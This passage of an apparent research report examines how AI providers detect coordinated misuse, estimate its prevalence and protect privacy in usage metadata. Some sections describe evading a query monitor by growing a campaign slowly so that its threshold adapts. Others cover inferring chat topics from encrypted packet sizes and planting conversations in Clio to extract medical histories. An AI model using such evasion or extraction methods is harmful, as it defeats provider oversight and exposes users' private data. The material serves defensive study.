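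In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed that packet sizes alone can be enough to guess what a chatbot wrote. They trained a language model to turn a series of word lengths into plausible sentences, which is easier because chatbots often repeat stock phrases. They reconstructed 29% of the answers accurately and inferred the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites slightly lower figures for the same work, 27% and 53%.

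In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect a single topic instead of recovering the text. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version to 28 models up to 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained a program on 80 of the versions, then tested whether it could recognise the other 20 from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

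The program's average precision across all levels of recall was 97% or more for 17 of the 28 models. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or also projected that an eavesdropper could find 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. But the published figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, and finding no false alarms among 2,300 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.3 per 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce about 13 false alarms and an average of 0.2 correct ones, a precision of 1.5%. The researchers advise reading these projections conservatively.

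Even a perfect version of this detector could show only that someone had asked about money laundering, not whether they were involved in it. The test questions included "Is money laundering illegal?", which a student or a bank's compliance officer might well ask.

McDonald and Bar Or collected all their main results before the companies introduced defences: OpenAI and xAI in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. One common defence adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the program's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. They think that is probably enough to remove the practical risk from current techniques. Sending several words at a time also helped with most models.

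That may be too optimistic for apps that other companies build on these models. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of setting up such services and found full defences in only one. They could still identify the topics of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy.

### From topics to tasks

The newest benchmark comes closer to showing what accounts are doing. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising, writing code and solving maths problems. Their program chose the right category 67% of the time using only the encrypted answers, compared with 17% for guessing.

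One of the categories was adversarial requests, the category closest to misuse. The program found 71% of them, and 66% of the requests it labeled adversarial were adversarial. A sixth of the test requests were adversarial. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%, so if only one request in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1% of the requests labeled adversarial would be correctly labeled.

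Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of software agents working on ten types of task, including fixing bugs, analysing contracts and bargaining. The program identified the task about 85% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 67–78% of the time from a single agent's. Accuracy fell to 52% when the program was trained on teams organised in one way and tested on teams organised in another.

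These were favourable conditions. The program only had to choose from a fixed list that covered every request, whereas a real platform would have many kinds of work that weren't on the list. The agents also all used the same small model on the researchers' own server.

An AI provider's usage log is normally less detailed than a recording of every packet, and may have only each request's start and end times and number of tokens. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave their program only the total volume of the answer, it chose the right category 37% of the time. That is poor, but more than twice as good as guessing, and a provider could improve on it by combining hundreds of requests from one account.

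A provider that promises to analyse "metadata only" can therefore still learn about content, just as a list of phone calls can suggest an illness. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes inferring topics from traffic as "uncomfortably close to the content". If a customer's employer or government is watching, a correct guess about the topic may harm the customer as much as the text itself would. A provider could be more precise by telling customers which fields it analyses and what it tries to infer from them.

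### Comparing what accounts ask

If metadata can't link the accounts or reveal their purpose, a program can compare the prompts themselves. Khilar tested this in the query-monitoring paper mentioned earlier, using real chats from WildChat and treating each network address as an account. In each test week, Khilar replaced some of the real accounts with 50 simulated campaign accounts. These sent about 1,640 prompts in total, or 33 each, so none stood out by volume. In the simplest campaigns, the prompts came from public collections of maths or programming problems.

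The monitor converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then summarises the topics each account asks about. It compares these summaries with the previous four weeks of traffic and looks for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same way. It also uses past weeks to set how unusual a group must be to trigger an alarm.

Khilar developed several detectors on one set of weeks, then ran them once, without changing them, on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often two of them raised an alarm. The first gives more weight to accounts whose topics are further from normal. The second ignores that distance and compares only the direction in which accounts differ from normal, so an account that asks half its questions about maths still resembles one that asks only about maths.

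| What the group sent | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign: maths problems from a public collection | 86% | 100% |
| Campaign: half maths problems, half real users' prompts | 0% | 57% |
| Campaign: real users' prompts, chosen to include more maths | 0% | 4% |
| Honest customer testing a model's maths from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Honest customer testing a model's maths from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% |
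| No group added | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Simple campaigns were easy to catch. Across three detectors, including one not shown here, the alarm rate for the maths problems was between 86% and 100%. But an honest customer who tested the model from ten accounts set off the alarms just as often. Both groups sent far more maths than ordinary users do, and the monitor has no information about how the answers are used. So even the prompts may not reveal harm that depends on how the customer uses the answers.

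### The most distinctive ordinary group

Khilar's main idea is that a monitor can see a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than every group of ordinary users does that week. Ordinary users form groups all the time, such as students with the same homework or a company's scripts that send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. If the provider wants false alarms in no more than a share *α* of weeks, it has to set the threshold *B* so that

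$$\Pr(\text{highest score of any ordinary group} \le B) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Suppose the highest-scoring ordinary group stays at or below 3.2 in 99 weeks out of 100. With a threshold of 3.2, a campaign that scores 4 triggers an alarm and one that scores 3 doesn't, even if 3 is far above the score of a typical group.

The worst case is a campaign whose prompts follow the same pattern as those of a real group. If such a group appears in a share *π* of weeks, no test of the prompts can do better than

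$$\text{share of campaign weeks caught} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If the false-alarm rate is 1% and a similar honest group appears in 20% of weeks, the limit is 5%. A relay may be close to this case because it forwards real users' prompts, but Khilar did not simulate one.

The threshold also has to change as ordinary users change. By one measure, coordination among ordinary accounts was 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks. An operator can exploit these adjustments by starting a campaign small and growing it slowly, so that the monitor adjusts to treat it as normal. In the later weeks, this tactic cut the second detector's success rate against a maths campaign from 98% to 32%.

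However, hiding made the answers less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each type of campaign and measured how much its maths improved. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. This result comes from one small model and one maths test, and it doesn't apply to a relay, which gets useful prompts from its customers.

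### Campaigns on a large platform

Campaigns made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests, but a campaign of fifty accounts on a platform with 100,000 would make up 0.05%. No detector was usable when campaigns made up 2.5% of accounts or less.

When Khilar gave the first detector the correct list of campaign accounts, their score was still above the threshold, even among 10,000 accounts. The detector had failed because it could no longer identify which accounts belonged to the campaign.

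Seed expansion avoids this problem. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the program added the 50 accounts whose topics differed from normal in the way most similar to the known accounts. This recovered 96–100% of the whole campaign from sets of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The conditions were favourable, since the program was given the campaign's size and Khilar set the thresholds using the test data. If none of the 50 added accounts was already known, at least 15 were outside the campaign, because only 35 campaign accounts remained to be found.

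A shared payment card, like timing, could identify the first few accounts, but any mistakes among them would affect which accounts the program adds.

### Summaries that nobody reads one by one

Anthropic's Clio goes further into the content, because a model reads the conversations and describes what people are doing. It works in four steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details.
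2. A program converts the answers to numbers and puts similar conversations into groups.
3. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and short description for it.
4. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a particular kind of writing.

When staff use Clio for research, it also discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes any group whose description contains private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, while guessing would get 5% right. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

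Clio found three kinds of coordinated abuse. In the first, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam. In the second, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for the explicit role-play described above. In the third, a group of accounts resold access to Claude. Some of these accounts varied their wording enough to escape a search for identical text, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

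Clio only provided the leads. Authorised staff then reviewed the accounts and could read conversations that Anthropic had flagged. The company says it doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a Clio group.

Privacy protections are also weaker in safety investigations. Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's assurance in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees have no access to raw conversations therefore applies to research but not to enforcement.

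Clio has trouble with rare behaviour because it looks for patterns across many conversations. If only one person asks about a dangerous virus, their conversations may not form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio can't establish what a user intends.

### Errors and leaks in the summaries

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how the company let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only group descriptions and totals. When a study reveals groups that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety staff.

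Those descriptions can make users look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because Claude's instructions slightly favour clear descriptions of harm. If researchers ask Claude what is wrong with each conversation and don't let it answer "nothing", it will find something wrong with all of them. Nobody reads the conversations in these studies, so such mistakes are hard to notice. The label "writing deceptive messages" is a reason to investigate a group, but it is weak evidence against any particular account in it.

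A summary can also reveal private information it was meant to hide. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations as targets. They planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target conversation and to influence the group's summary. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and almost everything they extracted was correct.

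Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London examine the group descriptions from the 2026 studies for two weeks, and the researchers could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not properly test attacks that use planted conversations. Anthropic discusses such attacks in its appendix but concludes that they would be far too difficult for what they could achieve.

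Suppose a study samples one conversation in 1,000 and discards groups smaller than 50. An attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen. That supports Anthropic's view of an attack on one particular person. But an operator with thousands of accounts could plant 49,000 conversations fairly easily, so the target is protected mostly by the low chance of being sampled.

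### Choosing how much to read

The three approaches give a provider different evidence.

| | Usage metadata | Comparing prompts | Clio-style summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program uses | times, token counts, cards, addresses | the meaning of each prompt | whole conversations |
| Evidence of coordination | strong if accounts share something rare | strong for simple campaigns in small groups | useful leads when many accounts do the same thing |
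| Evidence of harm | weak, unless having many accounts is itself the violation | weak, because honest tests look the same | better, but descriptions can exaggerate |
| What it tends to miss | small operations that look like office work | campaigns that are a tiny share of all accounts | rare behaviour |
| What staff see | linked accounts | accounts to review | group descriptions, plus the accounts in safety investigations |

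A provider can reduce the amount it reads by using metadata first. Suppose it has linked forty accounts, and 20% of their conversations involve writing scam messages. If a reviewer reads 20 conversations at random, the chance of seeing at least one scam is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

The provider can therefore learn what the group is doing without reading most of its conversations, or anything written by customers outside it.

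Reading a small sample of conversations works much less well for a relay. If only 1% of the relay's conversations are harmful, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a harmful one, and the reviewer would need to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. Most of those would belong to people who had done nothing wrong. A program could search all the relay's conversations for signs of harm and show staff only the likely cases, but it would still have to process everyone's prompts.

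## Can metadata measure how much misuse there is?

Metadata can help an AI provider measure misuse, but it can't produce a reliable figure on its own. Misuse is so rare that a tiny error in a detector can double the estimate. To correct that error, a person or a program has to check a random sample of accounts, and for most kinds of misuse this means examining their prompts. The misuse figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published are mostly counts of the misuse the companies caught.

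### What a count of banned accounts measures

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the first of four half-yearly totals. Anthropic has since updated the page several times.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
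| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's account bans fell by more than a third, doubled, and then rose nearly eightfold. Misuse may have grown, but a new detector or a wave of automated sign-ups could produce the same jump. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose from about 3% to 11% between the last two periods, so the later bans may include more mistakes. The categories may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic listed only violations of its usage policy on the page, but by January 2026 it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of accounts, so outsiders can't convert any of these counts into a rate.

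A more detailed dataset has a similar problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to a public catalogue of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one hacked computer to others on the same network.

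That is 6.5% of the dataset, not of all attackers who use Claude. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from the cyber accounts it had banned because it had enough detail about them. An attacker who uses Claude throughout a break-in probably leaves more detail than one who asks for a single script, so lateral movement may be less common among attackers overall than in the dataset.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The share would have risen by the same amount, without any change in the attackers, if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts relative to the others. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point out that attackers used more of the accounts to get help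 with work inside networks they had already entered. This supports their view that attackers changed, though it comes from the same selected accounts.

### Accounts, campaigns, requests or harm

The measured amount of misuse also depends on whether we count campaigns, accounts or requests. In Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's copying campaign involved about 20 times as many accounts as Zhipu's, but Zhipu's involved more than twice as many requests.

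OpenAI usually counts networks rather than accounts. It disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That figure isn't meaningfully comparable with Anthropic's millions of accounts.

None of these units measures harm well. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into one software company and then took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Counting accounts would give them less weight than someone who opened a few dozen accounts for free trials.

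Social platforms can get somewhat closer to measuring harm. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, measures the share of views that went to content that breaks its rules, so a post that nobody saw doesn't count. An AI provider can't measure propaganda this way, because its log doesn't record how many people read the articles its model wrote.

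### Why rare misuse is hard to count

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 900 abusive accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so its precision is about 8%. The false-positive rate is a tenth of the rate in the example at the start of this report, but abuse is also ten times rarer, so precision is no better.

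If the provider published the number of flags as its estimate of misuse, it would report 10,899 abusive accounts instead of 1,000.

A poor classifier can also distort comparisons between kinds of misuse, as *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) points out. Suppose a provider has 1,000 flags for malware at 30% precision and 400 for scams at 90%. Malware looks far more common, but only 300 of its flags are correct, compared with 360 for scams.

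If the provider knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the total without knowing which flags are wrong:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Here the flag rate is 0.10899%. Subtracting 0.1% leaves 0.00899%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.01%, or 1,000 accounts, which is correct.

Correcting for a model's labelling errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to label 2,977 British police incident logs. The model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After correction, the estimate was 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

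When one account in 10,000 is misused, the correction is much more sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. The table shows the effect if the provider believes this rate is 0.1% but the real rate is slightly different.

| Real false-positive rate | Accounts flagged | Estimated abusive accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 9,899 | −112 |
| 0.10% | 10,899 | 1,000 |
| 0.11% | 11,899 | 2,112 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point doubles the estimate to about 0.02%, or makes it negative. The same error could create a false trend. If the flag rate rose from 0.109% to 0.119% in a month, misuse might have doubled, or a new office VPN might have caused slightly more false positives.

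A wrong figure for recall matters far less. If recall were really 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would be 889 accounts. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest, where they tune the labelling program mainly to avoid false positives and treat sudden increases as suspect until someone checks them.

The provider would have to test the detector on about 380,000 innocent accounts to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Its final margin of error should also include any remaining uncertainty about that rate. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings in language models, does this by repeatedly resampling both the model's answers and the labelled examples used to measure the classifier's errors.

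The formula fails completely when the detector can't tell abuse from ordinary use. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automatic quality check on a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. In one batch, the check passed all 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With zero flags and zero recall, the formula divides zero by zero. A metadata detector would come close to this failure with the propaganda operations that used a single Claude account and looked like office work. It would flag them about as often as anyone else, so recall would be about the same as the false-positive rate, and the number of flags wouldn't show how many operations there were.

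### Estimating what two detectors missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that this method, called capture-recapture, assumes every fish is equally likely to be caught.

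An AI provider could use two detection channels in place of the two catches. If one finds *n*₁ abusive accounts, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose investigators find 400 abusive accounts through payment cards, a classifier that reads prompts finds 300, and 120 are on both lists. The estimated total is 400 × 300 / 120, or 1,000. The two methods found 580 different accounts, so about 420 remain undiscovered. Chapman's version of this formula, (*n*₁+1)(*n*₂+1)/(*m*+1) − 1, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the lists and *m* is the number of accounts on both, corrects for small counts and gives 997.

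The main difficulty is that careless operators are easier to catch through every channel. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 abusive accounts belong to careless operators and 600 to careful ones, and each channel independently catches 70% of the careless accounts and 10% of the careful ones.

| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found by each channel | 280 | 60 | 340 |
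| Found by both | 196 | 6 | 202 |
| Estimate | 400 | 600 | 572 |

The combined lists give an estimate of 572, which is 43% too low. Estimating the two groups separately and adding the results gives the right answer, but this only works if the provider can recognise careful operators, for example by their use of residential proxies. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods* (2021) extends this idea by estimating each case's chance of being found from many characteristics at once. If the provider can't observe whatever makes the accounts hard to find, it can still set a limit on how strongly the two lists might depend on each other. This produces a range instead of a single number, according to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026).

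Other errors raise the estimate. If the payment team bans accounts before the classifier has processed enough of their prompts, fewer accounts appear on both lists. With an overlap of 30 instead of 120, the estimate in the first example would be 4,000. If the provider still has the prompts, it could avoid this by running the classifier on each account's activity from before the ban.

False positives also inflate the total, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows that if one list is perfect, the estimate is too high by a factor equal to the reciprocal of the other list's precision. A list with 8% precision would make the estimate about 12 times too high, so investigators have to confirm the accounts before using the formula.

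Metadata can also give a wrong count when several people share the attribute being counted. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) simulated an eavesdropper who used capture-recapture to estimate how many regular visitors a website had on an anonymity network. The estimates were reasonable for small groups but far off once the group reached 1% of all users. One likely reason is that the eavesdropper counted the points where people entered the network, and several people could share one. An AI provider that counted operators by their network addresses would make the same kind of mistake when operators shared an address.

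### A lower limit without labelled accounts

Herley (2026), in *Estimating the Amount of Script-generated Traffic in a Mixture*, takes a different approach that needs no list of known bots. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, treats traffic as a mixture:

$$\text{Observed} = \alpha \cdot \text{Clean} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{Bot}$$

Here *α* is the share of traffic that is clean, meaning it comes from people. The method requires two features that are independent in clean traffic, such as country and day. These are independent if each country's share of clean traffic is the same every day.

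Suppose a chat service gets 60,000 requests a day from France and 40,000 from Spain for six days. On the seventh day, France still sends 60,000, but Spain sends 140,000. If clean traffic splits between the two countries in the same proportion every day, it can include at most 60,000 French and 40,000 Spanish requests a day, or 700,000 of the week's 800,000. So at most 87.5% of the traffic is clean, and at least 12.5% came from bots.

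The same equation can help sort individual requests. Herley and Schechter (2019) applied it to password guessing in *Distinguishing Attacks from Legitimate Authentication Traffic at Scale*. If 40,000 of the 140,000 requests from Spain on the seventh day are clean, the probability that any one of the 140,000 came from a bot is about 71%.

Herley tested the new method on the followers of Twitter accounts. It estimated that bots made up more than 90% of the followers of popular accounts for sale on an open market, and less than 20% of those of several academic conferences and well-known researchers. These results match expectations, although an account being for sale doesn't prove that its followers are fake. Herley also tested the method on groups that mixed clean and bot accounts in chosen proportions.

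The result is only a lower limit on bots, because the method would miss any number of bot requests that an operator sent from France and Spain in the usual 60:40 ratio. But if Spain's extra requests came from students the night before a national exam, the assumption of independence would be wrong and the method would count the students as bots.

The bigger obstacle for AI platforms is that they often allow automated use. Most API traffic comes from programs, so detecting a script doesn't distinguish a scammer from a law firm summarising contracts. The method would be more useful on a consumer chat service that forbids automated access, or for checking whether a sudden rise in sign-ups came from real people.

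### What telephone losses can and can't tell us

Telephone fraud can be measured in money. A phone company can add up the unpaid bills of the fraudsters it has caught. For a SIM box, it can multiply the minutes the box carried by the fee avoided per minute, so 500,000 minutes at 10 cents each would be a loss of $50,000. These figures are fairly reliable for known cases, but to estimate the total, the company still needs to know how many cases it missed.

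Totals based on victims' reports leave out people who never reported a loss. A speaker at an OpenAI forum cited $12 billion in reported US scam losses in one year. That figure also isn't limited to telephone scams, so it can't serve as a measure of phone fraud.

An AI provider can estimate the cost of some misuse in the same way. It knows how much free credit a network of false accounts used, or how large a bill a thief ran up on a stolen key. It can't use its logs to estimate the cost of a fake news article, and a scam victim's loss appears in a bank's records, not the provider's.

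### The figures providers have published

The clearest prevalence figures from an AI provider are about mental health rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates prevalence separately for users and messages.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
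| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For emotional reliance, the share of users is five times the share of messages, so a provider could make the problem look much larger or smaller by publishing only one of them. In the second row, the definitions also differ, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and gives no margins of error or false-positive rates. At a prevalence of 0.07%, even a false-positive rate of 0.05% would seriously distort the estimate.

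OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. It adds that people get help with identifying scams millions of times a month. If that meant three million times, the ratio would imply at least a million uses a month for scams. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it made the estimate, or whether it counted people, conversations or messages. Depending on the unit, a scammer who translates 200 messages might count the same as a pensioner who asks about one text, or 200 times as much.

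OpenAI can sample its users. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, and states who is in it. But the sample excludes banned users, so it leaves out many of the accounts a study of misuse would need.

Pinterest has measured the prevalence of policy-violating content every day for over a year, but keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential. An AI company might do the same, partly because a published figure would help people misusing its models judge how many of them the company was missing.

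### What a credible estimate would need

A credible estimate would start with a random sample from a stated population, for example all accounts that sent a request in March, including those the provider later banned. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a sample of 10,000 contains one on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. To get within about 20% of the true rate, the provider would need to sample about 960,000 accounts.

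An audit that finds no abuse still helps to limit estimates of how common abuse is. If careful reviewers find none in 30,000 randomly chosen accounts, the real share of abusive accounts is probably below 3/30,000, or 0.01%.

Metadata can reduce the work an audit takes if the provider samples accounts with high risk scores more heavily, then gives each of them less weight in the total. At Pinterest, this method increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. Because the risk score affects only the chance of selection, a bad score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

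The method is right on average, but any single audit could be well off because abuse is very rare among the ordinary-looking accounts. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million accounts look suspicious from their metadata, including 800 of the 1,000 abusive ones. Reviewers check 10,000 suspicious accounts and 10,000 others. In the first group they would find about 80 abusive accounts, each representing ten, which gives the correct 800. In the second group they would usually find none and miss the other 200, but about one audit in five would find at least one, and each one found would add 990 to the estimate.

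The provider also needs to measure its detector's errors on accounts from the same random sample. A test set of ordinary office workers' accounts would understate the false-positive rate on a platform with many schools and resellers.

Reviewers make mistakes too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. If reviewers wrongly judged one innocent account in 1,000 to be abusive, an audit of 960,000 accounts would produce about 960 false cases and fewer than 100 real ones. A second, independent review of each account judged abusive would remove most of these errors and add little work, because few accounts would need it.

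Reviewers could confirm free-trial abuse without reading any conversations. They would need to read prompts to confirm scams or propaganda, but only prompts from the sampled accounts.

A provider also needs metadata to convert a count of accounts into a count of campaigns. Suppose an audit of one account in 1,000 finds five that belong to a single network of 5,000, and one whose owner works alone. Each sampled account represents 1,000 accounts, so the estimates are 5,000 accounts in networks and 1,000 lone operators. Dividing the 5,000 networked accounts by the size of the network gives one campaign. If account linkage had wrongly split the network in half, the provider would count two campaigns.

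## How well can usage metadata be anonymised and still show coordination?

Outside researchers could check a provider's misuse figures if they had its logs, but those logs would also expose ordinary customers. A provider can fairly safely publish totals in which a thousand coordinated accounts stand out. Records detailed enough to show which accounts belong together are much harder to anonymise, because the same details can also link an ordinary person's accounts.

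### How phone records identify people

Researchers normally get call detail records with codes in place of names and numbers. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, 2013) examined such records for 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who knew where a person had been on four occasions, perhaps from dated photographs, could usually find that person's code and follow the rest of their movements. Making the records ten times coarser reduced the share of people who could be singled out by only about a fifth, because that share fell with roughly the tenth root of the resolution.

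Larger datasets don't remove the risk of re-identification either. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts that risk at 22% or more for records precise to an hour and about a square kilometre. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts at most 5%.

Call records can also reveal sensitive facts. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected records of 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from more than 800 volunteers, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a heart monitor, so the researchers inferred an irregular heartbeat. Another had often called a gun dealer and a rifle manufacturer's helpline, and probably owned a semi-automatic rifle. Chicago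 Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that the researchers also matched 82% of phone numbers to identities and identified the city of 57% of participants.

People remain recognisable even if the phone company changes their codes. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022), Creţu, Monti and colleagues trained a neural network to turn a week of someone's calls and texts into a profile. They then looked for the closest profile among 43,606 subscribers in an earlier week.

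| What the attacker has | Correct after 1 week | Correct after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own calls and texts | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Those of the person and their contacts | 52.4% | 24.3% |

A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the person was always in the dataset. A real attacker would often be looking for someone who wasn't in it.

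### What carries over to AI logs

Most of the accuracy in the second row came from the contacts, which an AI log doesn't have. Even the first row used details such as who started each exchange. Recognition rates would probably be lower for AI accounts, but recognition has worked on other kinds of log without contacts.

*Beyond Screen Time* (2026) tested whether people could be recognised from which apps they used, when, and in what order. In a group of adolescents, the first guess was correct 22% of the time, and the first five guesses included the right person 40% of the time. The daily rhythm of use alone also helped identify them. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* used web browsing and matched up to 90% of people across two halves of the same ten hours. An AI account usually offers far fewer models than there are websites to visit, so the choice of model should identify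 people less well.

Request times may be the most identifying field. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) examined logs from learning software with times rounded to the minute. Knowing a few of a person's timestamps was enough to single out most students in two small datasets, but fewer than 60% of Duolingo users and fewer than 30% of people in another large dataset.

The Chutes trace averages about 194 requests a second from 314,970 users. As a rough estimate, if the requests were spread evenly, an unrelated user would have a 0.06% chance of sending one in any given second. If a colleague knew, to the second, when you sent two requests, only about 0.1 unrelated users would match both on average. The colleague could therefore probably find your user code, and with it the times, models and token counts of everything else you sent that year. If the trace rounded times to the minute, the colleague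 would need the times of about four requests. In reality a few huge accounts would match every time, but they would be easy to distinguish from one person typing.

Some AI logs also contain a field that depends on what the user asked. Many companies send their staff's requests through a gateway, where a program called a router picks a cheap or an expensive model for each one. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven such systems and found that at least six can record which models were picked for each person without keeping any text. Chen could distinguish people who often asked medical questions from those who never did, with an AUC of 0.71, using 20 of one router's choices. The result is tentative because the labels for medical questions failed Chen's own quality check. If it holds, an employer could learn something about staff illnesses from a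 log that contains no prompts.

Removing the metadata and keeping the prompts doesn't make people anonymous either. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) compared anonymous chats with earlier chats by known users. They correctly matched at least one chat for 50–75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of a much larger group of WildChat users. At those settings, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of people who were not among the known users.

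### Codes and coarser records

Replacing account names, cards and addresses with fixed codes preserves almost all the links between accounts. Forty accounts that share the card code 8841 are as easy to spot as forty that share a real card number. Pham and colleagues grouped the WildChat conversations by user using only a coded IP address and two technical details from the browser, and Khilar used coded accounts to find the groups of rotating accounts in the Chutes trace.

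The codes also need a secret key. If a provider codes phone numbers with a standard public formula, anyone can run all ten billion ten-digit numbers through it and look up the results. *TokTier* (2026) describes a safer method for collecting logs from users of coding agents. Each contributor's computer codes the session and project identifiers with a key that never leaves that computer. Sessions from one contributor can still be matched to each other, but nobody can tell whether two contributors worked on the same project.

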